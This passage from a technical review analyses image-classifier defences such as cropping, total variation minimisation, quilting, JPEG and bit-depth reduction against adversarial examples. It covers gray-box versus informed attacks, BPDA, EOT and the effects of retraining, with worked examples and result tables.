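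If the model is invariant to the random transformation, the defence can't work, because every image, adversarial or not, gets the label it would have got without the defence. Defenders still train towards invariance because the transformation otherwise causes too many mistakes on clean images. The blog post *Can stochastic pre-processing defenses protect your models?* describes this training as "essentially teaching the model to ignore pre-processing altogether".

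A mathematical example reduces an image to a single number x. The two classes, labelled −1 and +1, are equally common, and within each class x follows a normal distribution centred on the label, with variance 1. The best classifier outputs +1 when x is positive and −1 when x is negative. The attacker can move x by up to ε, and the best move is always towards the other class. The attacker can choose this move without knowing the defence, so in this example a gray-box attacker does as much damage as a white-box one.

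The defence adds a random number with mean 1 and variance σ² to x. Retraining moves the classifier's dividing line between the classes from 0 to 1, which compensates for the average shift. The defender can then classify the same x many times with fresh random numbers and take a majority vote. With enough votes, the randomness cancels out and the system gives the same answer as the undefended classifier for every x.

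Gao and colleagues measure robustness as the share of correctly classified points that stay correct under attack. Let Φ(z) be the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and let Φ′(z) = Φ(z/√(1 + σ²)). The robustness is then

- Φ(1 − ε) / Φ(1) without the defence,
- (Φ′(−ε) + Φ′(2 − ε)) / (Φ′(0) + Φ′(2)) with the defence but no retraining,
- Φ′(1 − ε) / Φ′(1) after retraining,
- Φ(1 − ε) / Φ(1) again after retraining with a majority vote.

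With ε = 0.5 and σ² = 1, the undefended classifier gets Φ(1) = 84.1% of points right when they are clean and Φ(0.5) = 69.1% right under attack, so its robustness is 69.1/84.1, or 82%. With the defence but no retraining, robustness is (0.362 + 0.856)/(0.500 + 0.921), or 86%. The next table shows all four cases and how often each system agrees with the undefended classifier on clean points.

| System | Clean accuracy | Agreement | Correct points that stay correct | All points correct under attack |
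|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84% | 100% | 82% | 69% |
| Defence, no retraining | 71% | 75% | 86% | 61% |
| Defence, retrained | 76% | 82% | 84% | 64% |
| Defence, retrained, majority vote | 84% | 100% | 82% | 69% |

Without retraining, the defended system gets fewer points right under attack than a system with no defence, as the last column shows. It still scores higher on Gao and colleagues' measure of robustness, 86% against 82%, because the measure leaves out the many points it misclassifies even when they are clean. Retraining and voting remove this apparent gain.

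The defence moves the points of class +1 away from the dividing line, to an average of 2, and those of class −1 onto it, to an average of 0. Half of class −1 is then misclassified before any attack. Of the correctly classified points, 93% in class +1 survive the attack, but only 72% in class −1 do. The second group is smaller, so the average survival rate goes up.

Gao and colleagues prove that this trade-off holds generally within the same example. As the dividing line moves towards 1 from either side, agreement with the undefended classifier and clean accuracy both strictly increase, while robustness strictly decreases. A majority vote then returns all three to their undefended values.

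The appendix to the paper proves the theorem for noise of variance 1 and an attack of size 1, which moves a typical point of either class exactly onto the undefended classifier's dividing line. Half of all points then stay correct, wherever the defender puts the line. Robustness is therefore 0.5 divided by clean accuracy, so any gain in clean accuracy lowers it. The theorem thus shows that the defence's apparent benefit came from its errors, not that retraining lets the attacker fool the system on more points. Gao and colleagues also read it this way, writing that the observed robustness "is a result of these errors".

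### What fine-tuning did to real defences

Gao and colleagues then tested the trade-off on photographs. They used up to six transformations from BaRT, a defence that applies several random transformations in a random order. The classifier was a ResNet-34 with 96.9% accuracy on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. They attacked the classifier before and after fine-tuning it on transformed images for 30 epochs, using an automatically tuned version of PGD with 200 steps and a perturbation limit of 8/255.

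Fine-tuning raised accuracy on clean images to over 90%, but it also raised the attack's success rate to nearly 100%. The attack was the same before and after, so the change must come from the network. The *Appendix* shows that most of the protection was lost before clean accuracy recovered, so stopping fine-tuning early wouldn't have saved the defence.

This attacker knew about the transformations and included them in the attack, so the experiment isn't a gray-box test. The result is still relevant to gray-box attacks, because any protection that fine-tuning removes must have depended on the network not having been trained on transformed images.

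A second experiment gives exact figures for a simpler defence, which adds random noise to the image. The researchers used ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10 and targeted PGD with the same limit of 8/255.

| Standard deviation of the noise | Clean accuracy, before | Clean accuracy, after | Attack success, before | Attack success, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 23.4% | 83.6% | 52.1% | 63.1% |
| 0.25 | 14.7% | 77.9% | 1.1% | 29.5% |
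| 0.50 | 12.3% | 71.1% | 0.0% | 18.1% |
| 1.00 | 10.1% | 56.7% | 0.0% | 12.3% |

The network's accuracy was 10%, which is no better than guessing among ten classes. The noise stopped it from recognising anything and also stopped the attacker from steering it towards a chosen class, so the zeros in the fourth column aren't evidence of security.

After fine-tuning, the attack still failed on most images at the three higher noise levels. At a noise level of 0.50, the network classified 71% of clean images correctly and the attacker succeeded on only 18%. Fine-tuning did weaken the defence, as Gao and colleagues stress, but much of the protection remained. Training on noise can make the network less sensitive to small changes. In the *Appendix*, perturbations computed for one example photograph became visibly smoother as the training noise increased, which also fits the idea that retraining shifts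 the gradient towards changes that survive the transformation. How much protection retraining removes therefore depends on the transformation.

Retraining on transformed images is a form of data augmentation. *On Data Augmentation and Adversarial Risk* (2020), which looks at augmentation in general, reports that better accuracy didn't always come with a lower risk under attack. A defender who sees clean accuracy recover after retraining therefore can't conclude that the defence has become stronger.

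### Does the argument hold for bit depth and JPEG?

Gao and colleagues' theorem is about a random shift. Bit-depth reduction and JPEG compression are deterministic, so applying the trade-off to them goes beyond the theorem. The trade-off is easy to extend to rounding in the one-dimensional example. Rounding x to the nearest of the values ..., −1.5, −0.5, 0.5, 1.5, ... never changes its sign, so the classifier gives the same answer with or without rounding, and the rounding gives no protection. The BaRT experiment also included rounding, to between 8 and 200 levels, when it used five or more transformations, but the effect of rounding can't be separated from that of the others.

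A more serious difficulty is that the invariance condition has to hold for every image, including adversarial ones, but training encourages it only on the training images. JPEG compression could leave a network's label unchanged on every clean photograph and still change it on adversarial images. Such a network would be the ideal defence, and Gao and colleagues name it as a way out of their trade-off.

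Ordinary networks come close to this behaviour. In Das and colleagues' tests of SHIELD, JPEG compression at quality 80 raised an ordinary network's accuracy under I-FGSM by 50 percentage points, so it must have changed the predicted label of at least half the adversarial images. Accuracy on clean images hardly fell. *Feature Squeezing* (2017) uses this difference between adversarial and clean images to detect attacks. It compares the network's predictions with and without bit-depth reduction or smoothing, and rejects the image if they differ too much. The paper leaves attackers who know about the defence to future work.

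The network in those SHIELD tests hadn't been retrained for the quality in use. When Yue and colleagues tested PGD after retraining, accuracy was about 10% with either transformation, so the wrong labels carried over on nearly all images. They used small grey images, so it isn't clear how complete the effect is on large colour photographs. Testers could measure it by reporting how often the retrained network gives x′ and g(x′) the same label, alongside the same figure for clean images.

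Chen and colleagues report a related result for networks trained on adversarial images. Under attack on CIFAR-10, these networks reached 45.6% accuracy without rounding and at most 50% with it, so nearly all the robustness came from adversarial training.

*Discretization based Solutions for Secure Machine Learning against Adversarial Attacks* (Panda, Chakraborty and Roy, 2019) reports that networks with 2-bit inputs lose only 1 to 2 points of accuracy under attack, on datasets from MNIST to ImageNet. This is hard to reconcile with the results of Chen and colleagues, whose retrained 3-bit (8-level) network fell to 28.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the attacker could change each value by only 2/255. The number of levels may explain part of the difference. With 2 bits, the four allowed values are 85 grey levels apart, and raising evenly spread pixel values by 8 moves only about 9% of them over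 a threshold. The network's gradient between levels may also be a poor guide for the attacker. *TREND* also reports that adversarial images from 1-bit and 2-bit networks transferred badly. The usable-gradient explanation is therefore better supported for 3 bits, the setting that Guo and colleagues tested, than for 2.

Training a network on a transformation does not always make that transformation useless as a defense. Even the ordinary ResNet-50 of Guo and colleagues had seen random crops in training, yet cropping still worked fairly well, unlike bit-depth reduction and JPEG compression. This is probably because the network was only partly invariant to cropping. Each of the 30 crops at test time covers only about 16% of the image, and the network classified 65% of clean images correctly with cropping, compared with 76% without. The strength of the defense depends on how invariant the network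 has become, and above all on whether the invariance extends to adversarial images.

### Compression that makes attacks easier

Compression can also help the attacker. In *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction*, Evans, Jandu and colleagues (2026) studied attackers who alter an image after compression. The attacker compresses the photograph, takes the result as the starting image, and perturbs it using the network's gradient. As in the gray-box test, the attacker doesn't have to differentiate JPEG. The researchers didn't retrain the networks on compressed images.

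They argue that compression moves images closer to the decision boundary. To measure this, they took 100 correctly classified images, sampled a grid of 61 by 61 nearby images around each, and compressed every one. As the JPEG quality fell from 95 to 10, the network classified fewer of these neighbours correctly, and the correct label's average margin over the highest-scoring other label shrank.

Compressing images before an attack lowers accuracy less than the headline comparisons suggest. On ImageNet, ResNet-50 had 52.5% accuracy under FGSM and 32.6% when compression came first, but the listed perturbation limit was 0.01 for the attack on uncompressed images and 0.02 for the attack on compressed ones. Where the limits were equal, on CIFAR-100 with ResNet-18, compressing first lowered accuracy from 42.1% to 38.2% at ε = 0.02 and from 4.5% to 3.8% at ε = 0.08. Errors that compression causes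 by itself could account for some of that drop. On six adversarially trained networks, the drop under FGSM was larger, at 7 to 9 points. In some results, accuracy was higher with compression. Under PGD, for example, ResNet-18 had 0.01% accuracy on uncompressed CIFAR-100 images and 4.7% on compressed ones.

Evans and colleagues also offer a proof that compression shrinks the distance to the boundary, but it isn't convincing. The proof assumes that a small change in the image causes only a proportionally small change in the compressed version, which is false near a rounding threshold. Even where the assumption holds, it gives only a minimum distance to the boundary, and the proof needs a maximum.

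A pre-processing defence reverses this order, compressing the image after the attack. Evans and colleagues tested this too, and JPEG raised ResNet-18's accuracy from 23.4% to 45.9%, much as in earlier tests without retraining. Their measurements suggest one reason the recovery is only partial. If compression leaves an image closer to the decision boundary, less of the perturbation has to survive to keep the image misclassified. Retraining on compressed images might move the boundary away again, but it would also give an attacker who obtains the new weights a gradient suited to compressed images.

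## Comparing cropping, total variation minimisation and image quilting

In the test after retraining, cropping, total variation minimisation and image quilting all did better than bit-depth reduction and JPEG compression. With these three, the network correctly classified up to about half of the adversarial images when the attacker didn't know about the transformation. Guo and colleagues think randomness is the main reason, but their own settings and two later studies suggest that other causes matter more.

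### Cropping and rescaling

The cropping defence cuts 30 random 90-by-90-pixel squares from the 224-by-224 image, enlarges each to 224 by 224, and averages the network's predictions over all 30. Each square can sit in any of 135 × 135 = 18,225 positions.

Enlarging a crop stretches both the picture and the perturbation by a factor of about 2.5. A pattern that alternated from pixel to pixel becomes blobs two or three pixels wide, and its position in the network's input changes. The network can still recognise a larger, off-centre dog because its training images included many such dogs, but the attacker fitted the perturbation to one position and one scale. Guo and colleagues infer from their results that adversarial images are sensitive to changes in both.

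Since an ordinary ResNet-50 already trains on random crops, the tests before and after retraining are nearly the same test for this defence.

### Total variation minimisation

This method throws away about half of the image's values at random and rebuilds the image from the rest. Let x be the incoming image and z the rebuilt one. The mask X is 1 for each value the defence keeps and 0 for each value it drops, with separate draws for the three colours at a pixel. The defence chooses the z that minimises

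‖X ⊙ (z − x)‖₂ + λ · TV(z)

where ⊙ multiplies the two arrays entry by entry and λ = 0.03. The first term penalises differences from the kept values. TV(z), the total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so the second term penalises fine detail. Dropped values don't enter the first term at all, and the second fills them in from their surroundings.

The formula printed in the paper has 1 − X where X stands above, which would fit the new image to the dropped values. This contradicts the paper's text, and the code that Guo and colleagues released fits the kept values. The error wouldn't have affected the results, because with a drop probability of one half, the kept and dropped values are equally random halves of the image.

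Consider a single row of pixels, with half the sum of squared differences as the first term, as in the code. Suppose the row was a uniform 0.5 before an attack, and the five kept pixels now alternate between 0.53 and 0.47. Reproducing them exactly takes four changes of 0.06, so the objective is 0.03 × 0.24 = 0.0072. A flat row at 0.5 gives only ½ × 5 × 0.03² = 0.00225, so the defence smooths the pattern away. Now suppose the kept pixels cross a real edge, with two at 0.2 and three at 0.8. Reproducing the edge gives 0.03 × 0.6 = 0.018, but any flat row gives at least 0.216, so the edge stays.

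If the attacker instead raises the whole row by 0.03, the total variation doesn't change and the rebuilt row is 0.03 brighter. Like JPEG, total variation minimisation removes fine patterns and keeps smooth ones. In an example image from Guo and colleagues, attacked with I-FGSM at a dissimilarity of 0.075, the method removed almost all of the perturbation from the plain background. In detailed regions, it also altered the picture itself.

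### Image quilting

Quilting rebuilds the image entirely from pieces of other photographs. Guo and colleagues collected one million patches of 5 by 5 pixels from random places in the ImageNet training set. The defence then works in four steps:

1. It divides the incoming image into overlapping 5-by-5 patches. With the two-pixel overlap in the released code, a 224-by-224 image gives 73 × 73 = 5,329 of them.
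2. For each patch, it finds the 10 patches in the database with the closest pixel values.
3. It picks one of the 10 at random.
4. It pastes the chosen patches together, cutting each overlap along the line where the join shows least.

The attacker can still influence which database patches image quilting selects, even though they haven't altered any pixel in the output. If they raise the pixel values in a stretch of sky by 0.03, the closest database patches will tend to be brighter too.

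Quilting is another kind of rounding. A 5-by-5 colour patch is a list of 75 numbers, and the defence replaces it with one of a million allowed lists, much as bit-depth reduction replaces a pixel value with one of eight levels. If we ignore the random pick, a perturbation too small to change the closest match disappears, and a slightly larger one brings in a different patch. Unlike the eight levels, the allowed patches come from real photographs, so the database lacks most of the patterns an attacker would want to add.

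### Results before and after retraining

On the ordinary network, cropping gave 40% to 60% accuracy under attack, while total variation minimisation and quilting gave 30% to 40%. Quilting's accuracy hardly fell as the attacks got stronger, but it started low because the network had trouble recognising quilted pictures even without an attack.

The next table shows the accuracies Guo and colleagues measured after retraining, at an average dissimilarity of 0.06. The attacker had the weights of the network under test. The last column is for ensemble adversarial training, a rival defence that changes the network's training instead of its input.

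| Attack | Cropping | Total variation minimisation | Quilting | Ensemble adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.4% | 66.3% | 69.7% | 80.3% |
| FGSM | 49.5% | 31.4% | 39.6% | 69.2% |
| I-FGSM | 43.9% | 41.0% | 33.2% | 5.1% |
| DeepFool | 44.9% | 44.7% | 34.5% | 1.8% |
| CW-L2 | 41.1% | 48.4% | 30.5% | 22.2% |

An attacker can choose the attack, so the lowest figure in each column matters most, though trying all four attacks on every image would work even better. The lowest figure is 41% for cropping and 31% for each of the other two, so cropping, the simplest of the three defences, did best in this test. Guo and colleagues nevertheless call total variation minimisation and quilting their two best defences, which fits quilting's results in the transfer test better than the results above.

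According to the abstract, the best defence eliminates 60% of strong gray-box attacks. This figure is presumably the defence's accuracy of about 45% divided by the ordinary network's 76%.

The column for total variation minimisation is odd because FGSM, usually the crudest of the four attacks, did the most damage, and CW-L2 did the least. The scaling factors in the released code may help explain this. To reach a dissimilarity of about 0.06, Guo and colleagues multiplied CW-L2's perturbation by 126 for this network, compared with 31.5 for the ordinary network and 17.4 for the quilting network. Before enlargement, the average perturbation must have been only about 0.0005.

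One possible reason is that the retrained network misclassifies many ordinary photographs, because it was trained only on rebuilt ones. CW-L2 doesn't change an image that the network already misclassifies, so the perturbation is zero even after it is multiplied by 126. The defence then rebuilds an unattacked image, which the network recognises. FGSM, by contrast, changes every pixel of every image. If this explanation is right, the 48.4% overstates how well the defence works. Running clean photographs through the retrained network without the transformation would show whether it is.

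Combining all three transformations raised accuracy against DeepFool to 51.5%, nearly seven points above cropping alone. In the transfer test, such a combination gained only one or two points. For that test, Guo and colleagues gave quilting half the weight and split the other half among ten images rebuilt by total variation minimisation, each from a new random selection of pixels. They also averaged over ten crops of every transformed image.

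They don't say how the gray-box attacker handled a system with more than one retrained network. If the attacker used only one network's weights, some of the seven points may be because the attack transferred imperfectly to the others.

### The comparison with ensemble adversarial training

Ensemble adversarial training, a method from Tramèr and colleagues, retrains a network on adversarial images made to fool several other networks. Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019) write in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* that the method's inventors expected it to help particularly against black-box attacks. Guo and colleagues tested a network that Tramèr and colleagues had trained on FGSM images, and report that their own transformations were 18 to 24 times more robust than that network against DeepFool.

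The ratio is so large mainly because the rival network's accuracy was only 1.8%. The absolute gap is still a large 33 to 43 points, but the test conditions differed. The rival network was an Inception-ResNet-v2, a larger architecture with 80.3% accuracy on clean images. (A caption in the paper labels it Inception-v4, but the text and code both use Inception-ResNet-v2.) It had also been trained on FGSM images, which helps to explain its 69% accuracy in the FGSM row.

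The attacker's knowledge makes a bigger difference. Adversarial training has no transformation to hide, so an attacker with the weights knows the whole defence. This makes the last column a white-box result, while the other three are gray-box. But Guo and colleagues point out that their own defences were at a disadvantage because they were designed without advance knowledge of the attacks. A fairer test would apply the same hidden transformation to the inputs of both networks.

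A stronger baseline, adversarial training with PGD, was also available. Wiyatno and colleagues note that it was the only defence in Athalye and colleagues' evaluation that performed as claimed. The comparison does show that FGSM-based training protects poorly against iterative attacks, but it provides little evidence on whether hiding a transformation is better than adversarial training in general.

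### Is randomness the cause?

Guo and colleagues argue that a random defence forces the attacker to find a perturbation that works on many transformed images instead of one. A gray-box attacker doesn't try to do this, so the argument can't explain the gray-box results.

Quilting provides some direct evidence. In the tests before retraining and in the transfer test, Guo and colleagues always used the single closest patch, so quilting involved no random choice. They found it "particularly effective" against strong attacks in the transfer test. In later experiments, including the one after retraining, they chose randomly among 10 patches, and they didn't report the test after retraining with a single patch.

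Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, give a simple proof that a fixed draw would do as well. They compare a defence that makes fresh random choices for every image with a copy that makes them once and keeps them. On a single try, both have the same expected accuracy, because the fixed choices also came from a random draw.

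If the attacker can submit the same image repeatedly, the random version does worse than the fixed one. Suppose each version has a 90% chance of classifying an adversarial image correctly. The random version's chance of doing so ten times in a row is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. The fixed version gives the same answer every time, so its chance stays at 90%.

Lucas and colleagues also attacked three published defences on CIFAR-10, each with random draws and with the draws fixed. Their attacker knew the defences, which made this test harder than the gray-box one. Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a majority vote. Its fixed and random versions were equally accurate once they used about five copies, which suggests that the benefit comes from voting. A defence that cleans images with an energy-based model, a network that scores how natural an image looks, did nearly as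 well with fixed noise as with random noise.

Their third case is DiffPure, which adds noise to an image and removes it with a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators. It kept 88% accuracy with fresh noise and 67% with one fixed noise pattern. Lucas and colleagues stress that most of the robustness remained, but 21 points is a large loss. Alternating between two fixed patterns brought accuracy back to 83%, and cycling through three removed the gap. Some variation therefore helped against an attacker who knew the defence, but very little was needed. A gray-box attacker doesn't use the noise pattern, so there's no reason to expect the same loss in a gray-box test.

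The strongest evidence for randomness comes from Sharad, Truong and colleagues (2018), in *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples*. They added random noise to each image before applying a simple filter, and ran a gray-box test on an ordinary ImageNet network without retraining it. The noise changed each colour value by up to 0.1 in either direction, or about 25 grey levels. The table gives accuracy without and with noise. The average covers nine attacks, seven of which search for very small perturbations.

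| Filter | Average under attack | FGSM only | Clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.8% → 67.8% | 1% → 34.7% | 69.7% → 64.0% |
| 5-bit reduction | 30.6% → 68.0% | 2% → 34.9% | 69.4% → 63.0% |
| 4-bit reduction | 52.1% → 67.9% | 5% → 35.6% | 68.0% → 61.0% |
| Median filter, 2 by 2 | 68.1% → 66.5% | 22% → 53.4% | 65.4% → 57.0% |

Adding noise more than doubled the average accuracy of 5-bit reduction, but noise with no filter did just as well, so the reduction itself added almost nothing. The median filter reached the same average without noise, and adding noise lowered that average slightly. Against FGSM, whose perturbations are larger, the median filter with noise reached 53% accuracy, compared with 22% for the filter alone and 35% for noise alone.

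Sharad and colleagues conclude that randomness helps against gray-box attacks and can do so without retraining. Their results show that noise helps, but not that it has to be different each time. By the argument from Lucas and colleagues, a noise pattern drawn once and reused for every image should do equally well on average, as long as the attacker ignores it. In this test, the noise seems to help because it disrupts the perturbation rather than because it is unpredictable.

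### Other explanations

Guo and colleagues' comparison of the five transformations was uneven because they tested only one setting of each, and JPEG at quality 75 is mild. Cropping, total variation minimisation and quilting lowered clean accuracy by six to eleven points, even on networks trained to handle them. In Das and colleagues' tests, JPEG at quality 80 lowered the ordinary network's clean accuracy by less than two points. JPEG might have come closer to the other three defences at a setting that reduced clean accuracy as much as they did.

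Larger changes to the image can't fully explain why some defences work better, though, because rounding to 3 bits also changes an image a lot and was still a weak defence.

Smoothing alone also does not seem to explain why total variation minimisation works. Das and colleagues tried plain total variation denoising, which penalises fine detail but drops no pixels, and on an ordinary network it did about as well as JPEG. The remaining possible explanations are the dropped pixels, the strength of the smoothing and the retraining.

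Averaging probably helps cropping. If a perturbation survives in only a few of the 30 crops, the predictions for the other crops can outweigh its effect, as with the noisy copies in randomised smoothing. Averaging can't explain the results for total variation minimisation and image quilting, because Guo and colleagues describe averaging for them only in the combined defence.

Incomplete invariance is a likely reason for cropping's success, and it fits the figures for the other two transformations as well. None of the three defended systems gets above 70% on clean images, so retraining hasn't taught the networks to ignore the transformations. Cropping has the lowest clean accuracy and the highest average accuracy over the four attacks (45%). Quilting has the highest clean accuracy and the lowest average under attack (34%), and total variation minimisation is in the middle on both (41% under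 attack). One would also expect this order from the trade-off that Gao and colleagues describe, though three transformations are too few to establish it.

### An experiment that would separate the causes

One could test each explanation by repeating the after-retraining test with the same four attacks and perturbation sizes, changing one thing at a time.

| Possible cause | Change to the test | Result if the cause matters |
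|---|---|---|
| Unpredictability | Draw the crops, dropped pixels and patch choices once, then reuse them for every image | Accuracy under attack falls |
| Averaging | Use one crop instead of 30, and average 30 rebuilt images instead of using one | Cropping gets worse and total variation minimisation gets better |
| Harsher settings | Compress and round more heavily, retraining each time, until clean accuracy is about 66% | JPEG and bit-depth reduction catch up |
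| Incomplete invariance | Train the cropping network longer, on crops of exactly the size used at test time | Clean accuracy rises and accuracy under attack falls |

The test of unpredictability takes the least work, because it needs no new network. Guo and colleagues' code already includes an option for nine crops at fixed positions in a three-by-three grid, which a tester could compare with nine random crops. Repeating the fixed version with several draws and averaging the results would reduce the influence of one lucky or unlucky draw. If Lucas and colleagues are right, there will be almost no difference between the fixed and random versions.

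*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends a similar procedure for attackers who know the defence. The tester first fixes the random draw and checks that the attack succeeds, then restores the randomness step by step and checks that the success rate falls. If the attack fails with the draw fixed, it is probably faulty. Running both versions would show whether randomness helps only against attackers who try to account for it. Athalye and colleagues defeated these defences with informed attacks, so any such help was limited.

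### What the protection costs

Cropping needs no special software, but the network has to process 30 images instead of one. For every image, total variation minimisation solves an optimisation problem, and quilting searches a database of a million patches more than 5,000 times. Guo and colleagues warn in a code comment that applying the defences as images arrive is "VERY SLOW", and they note in the documentation that quilting takes too much computation to run during training.

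They therefore transform the training images in advance and save them. Saving a fresh set of crops of all 1.2 million photographs for each of the code's default 90 passes through the data would mean storing 108 million images. Das and colleagues doubt that total variation denoising or quilting is practical in systems that must respond in real time, and give this as a reason for choosing JPEG.

All three transformations reduce accuracy on clean images, which affects every user. The ordinary network scores 76% on these images; cropping loses 10.6 points, total variation minimisation 9.7 and quilting 6.3. Suppose the undefended network gets every CW-L2 image wrong, which is close to what Guo and colleagues found. Cropping then gains 41 points on attacked images and loses 10.6 on clean ones, so it increases the total number of correct labels only if more than about 20% of incoming images are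 adversarial. For the other two transformations, the threshold is about 17%. Few services can expect that many attacks. But if a mistake on an adversarial image does ten times as much harm as an ordinary mistake, the threshold falls to between 2% and 3%.

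## Repeating the test with an attacker who knows the transformation

Cropping, total variation minimisation and image quilting did fairly well against an attacker who didn't know about them. To find out how much of their success depends on secrecy, an evaluator repeats the test with the same network, images and perturbation size, but tells the attacker which transformation the system uses. For example, if an undefended network is 0% accurate under attack, and the defended one is 45% accurate against the unaware attacker and 5% accurate against the informed one, secrecy accounts for 40 of the 45 points.

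The informed attacker can always ignore the extra information, so if the classifier's accuracy rises when the attacker learns more, the informed attack is faulty. Even a sound attack gives only an upper limit on the defence's accuracy, since someone may later find a better one. Athalye and colleagues point out that one working attack shows that a defence fails, whereas a defender has to show that no attack can succeed.

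### Replacing the missing derivative

The informed attacker's gradient, J(x)ᵀ · ∇L(g(x)), contains the transformation's derivatives J(x). For bit-depth reduction, these derivatives are almost always zero, so the attack leaves the image unchanged. Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), a technique from Athalye and colleagues, avoids this by replacing the transformation, in the backward pass only, with a similar function that has a useful derivative. The attacker still runs the real transformation in the forward pass, so the network receives the same input as in normal use.

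For a transformation that barely changes the image, the simplest stand-in is the identity function, which returns its input unchanged and has a derivative of 1. J(x) then drops out:

gradient of L(g(x)) ≈ ∇L(z), evaluated at z = g(x)

In practice, the attacker who knows the transformation applies it to the image, computes the gradient of the network's loss at the transformed image, and applies the step to the untransformed image. The gray-box attacker computes the gradient at the untransformed image, ∇L(x), so the two attacks differ only in where they evaluate the gradient.

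3-bit rounding turns a pixel value of 0.48 into 3/7. If the loss rises at a rate of 2 as that input to the network increases, the true derivative of the loss with respect to the pixel is still 0, because 0.481 also rounds to 3/7. BPDA uses 2 as the derivative instead. With steps of 0.01, the attack raises the pixel to 0.49, which doesn't change the network's input, and then to 0.50, which rounds to 4/7, so a total change of 0.02 moves the input by 0.143. If the loss at 4/7 falls as the input increases further, the next step takes the pixel back below the threshold, a correction that a gray-box attacker never gets.

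The identity's slope is wrong at every pixel value, since the true slope is either zero or undefined, but it matches the average change that rounding produces when pixel values are evenly spread. An attack combines gradients from thousands of pixels over many steps, so many of the errors cancel. BPDA still usually needs more steps than an attack with exact gradients.

Knowing the thresholds can even let an attacker succeed with a smaller perturbation. DeepFool's perturbation of the three-pixel image (0.5, 0.4, 0.6) had a length of 0.107, and rounding undid it. An attacker who knows the thresholds can lower the first pixel to 0.49, raise the second to 0.5 and leave the third alone. The rounded image is then (3/7, 4/7, 4/7), which scores −2/7, so the classifier labels it "dog". This perturbation has a length of 0.100.

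The identity can't stand in for a transformation that changes the format of the image. Thermometer encoding, another defence that rounds pixel values, turns each value into a row of zeros and ones. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Athalye and colleagues instead used a smooth ramp for each entry in the row. The inventors' attack had left 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031. BPDA left 0% at the same ε and 1% at half that perturbation.

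They also found that the real transformation has to stay in the forward pass. When the stand-in was used in both the forward and backward passes, the attack was many times less effective against thermometer encoding and failed completely against PixelDefend, a defence that cleans images with a generative model.

### A JPEG with a gradient

Shin and Song (2017), in *JPEG-resistant Adversarial Images*, took a different approach and built a version of JPEG that has a gradient. Only the rounding step needed replacing. Let c be a coefficient divided by its quantisation step, and let ⌊c⌉ be the nearest whole number. They replace ⌊c⌉ with

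⌊c⌉ + (c − ⌊c⌉)³

which has the slope 3(c − ⌊c⌉)². The replacement is never more than 0.125 away from the true rounded value.

For a coefficient of 22 and a step of 50, c is 0.44. Real JPEG rounds this to 0, while the approximation gives 0.085 with a slope of 0.58. For a coefficient of 5, c is 0.1 and the slope is only 0.03. The gradient is therefore largest for coefficients close to a rounding threshold, which a small perturbation can push across.

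The table gives the accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50, which Shin and Song did not retrain, on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The attack is a ten-step I-FGSM that changes each pixel value by at most 3/255.

| Attack computes gradients through | No JPEG | Quality 75 | Quality 50 | Quality 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 70.7% | 66.3% | 64.7% | 60.2% |
| The network alone (unaware attacker) | 0.2% | 9.5% | 30.4% | 44.2% |
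| JPEG at quality 50 | 23.3% | 6.5% | 0.6% | 45.9% |
| All three qualities, and no JPEG | 1.0% | 1.1% | 4.6% | 10.6% |

An attacker who knows that the JPEG quality is 50 reduces accuracy from 30.4% to 0.6%. If the defender uses quality 25 instead, the same images reduce accuracy no more than the unaware attack does. A secret quality setting therefore helps against an attacker who assumes a single value.

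The JPEG quality setting offers much less protection against an attacker who optimises for several qualities at once. Shin and Song computed a gradient for each quality and gave more weight to the qualities where the loss was still low. This attack cut accuracy at quality 25 from 44.2% to 10.6%. They tested it only on the qualities they had optimised it for, so it isn't clear how well it would work at others, such as quality 35.

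Their headline figure is that the informed attack succeeded 691 times as often as the unaware one, in a targeted attack with changes of up to 7/255 against JPEG at quality 25. The informed attack succeeded on 69.1% of the images and the unaware attack on 0.1%, which is one photograph. The 69.1% success rate is more informative than the ratio, which depends on that single photograph.

Later versions of differentiable JPEG reproduce the real encoder more closely. The one that Reich and colleagues proposed in 2024 also gives gradients with respect to the quality setting.

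### Averaging over random draws

A random defence creates a different problem, because the gradient for one random crop may point the wrong way for the next. Expectation over Transformation (EOT) averages the gradient over m fresh draws t₁, ..., tₘ of the transformation:

gradient of the average loss ≈ (1/m) · Σⱼ (gradient of L(tⱼ(x)) with respect to x)

Suppose the gradient for some pixel is +3 with one crop, −1 with a second and +1 with a third. An attack that uses only the second crop would lower the pixel, but EOT raises it because the average of the three gradients is +1.

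Cropping is differentiable, so the attacker needs only EOT to attack it. Attacking total variation minimisation or quilting takes both EOT and BPDA. The attacker draws several random versions of the defence, uses BPDA to get a gradient for each, and averages the gradients.

Approximating the gradient of a whole defence with that of the identity can be cruder than necessary. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) examines a defence related to total variation minimisation that drops random pixels and fills them in by matrix estimation. For any one draw, dropping pixels is differentiable, with a derivative of 1 for each kept pixel and 0 for each dropped pixel. An attacker can therefore differentiate the dropping exactly and approximate only the filling-in. The paper's attack also combines BPDA with EOT, averaging over 40 random sets of dropped pixels at each attack step.

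Successes are also harder to count against a random defence, because an image that fools the classifier on one random draw may not fool it on the next, and a system that averages many predictions may classify the image correctly. *Stochastic Security* (2020) argues that evaluators should judge an attack against the defence's average prediction, estimated from enough draws to be accurate, and that the usual 10 to 30 may be too few. For two random defences, Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong ten times out of ten.

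Randomness can make an attack slower. Sharad and colleagues ran informed attacks on 100 ImageNet images and counted how many steps each needed to reach the same level of success. Attacks on cropping took about 20 to 50 steps, depending on the crop size. Attacks on random noise followed by bit-depth reduction took about 45 or 140, depending on the amount of noise, and they conclude that the noise defence is better. But the extra steps give little protection, because an attacker who needs only one image can easily wait for 140 steps. According to Athalye and colleagues, increasing the time an attack takes from one second to ten does not make a defence more robust.

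### The 2018 attack on the five transformations

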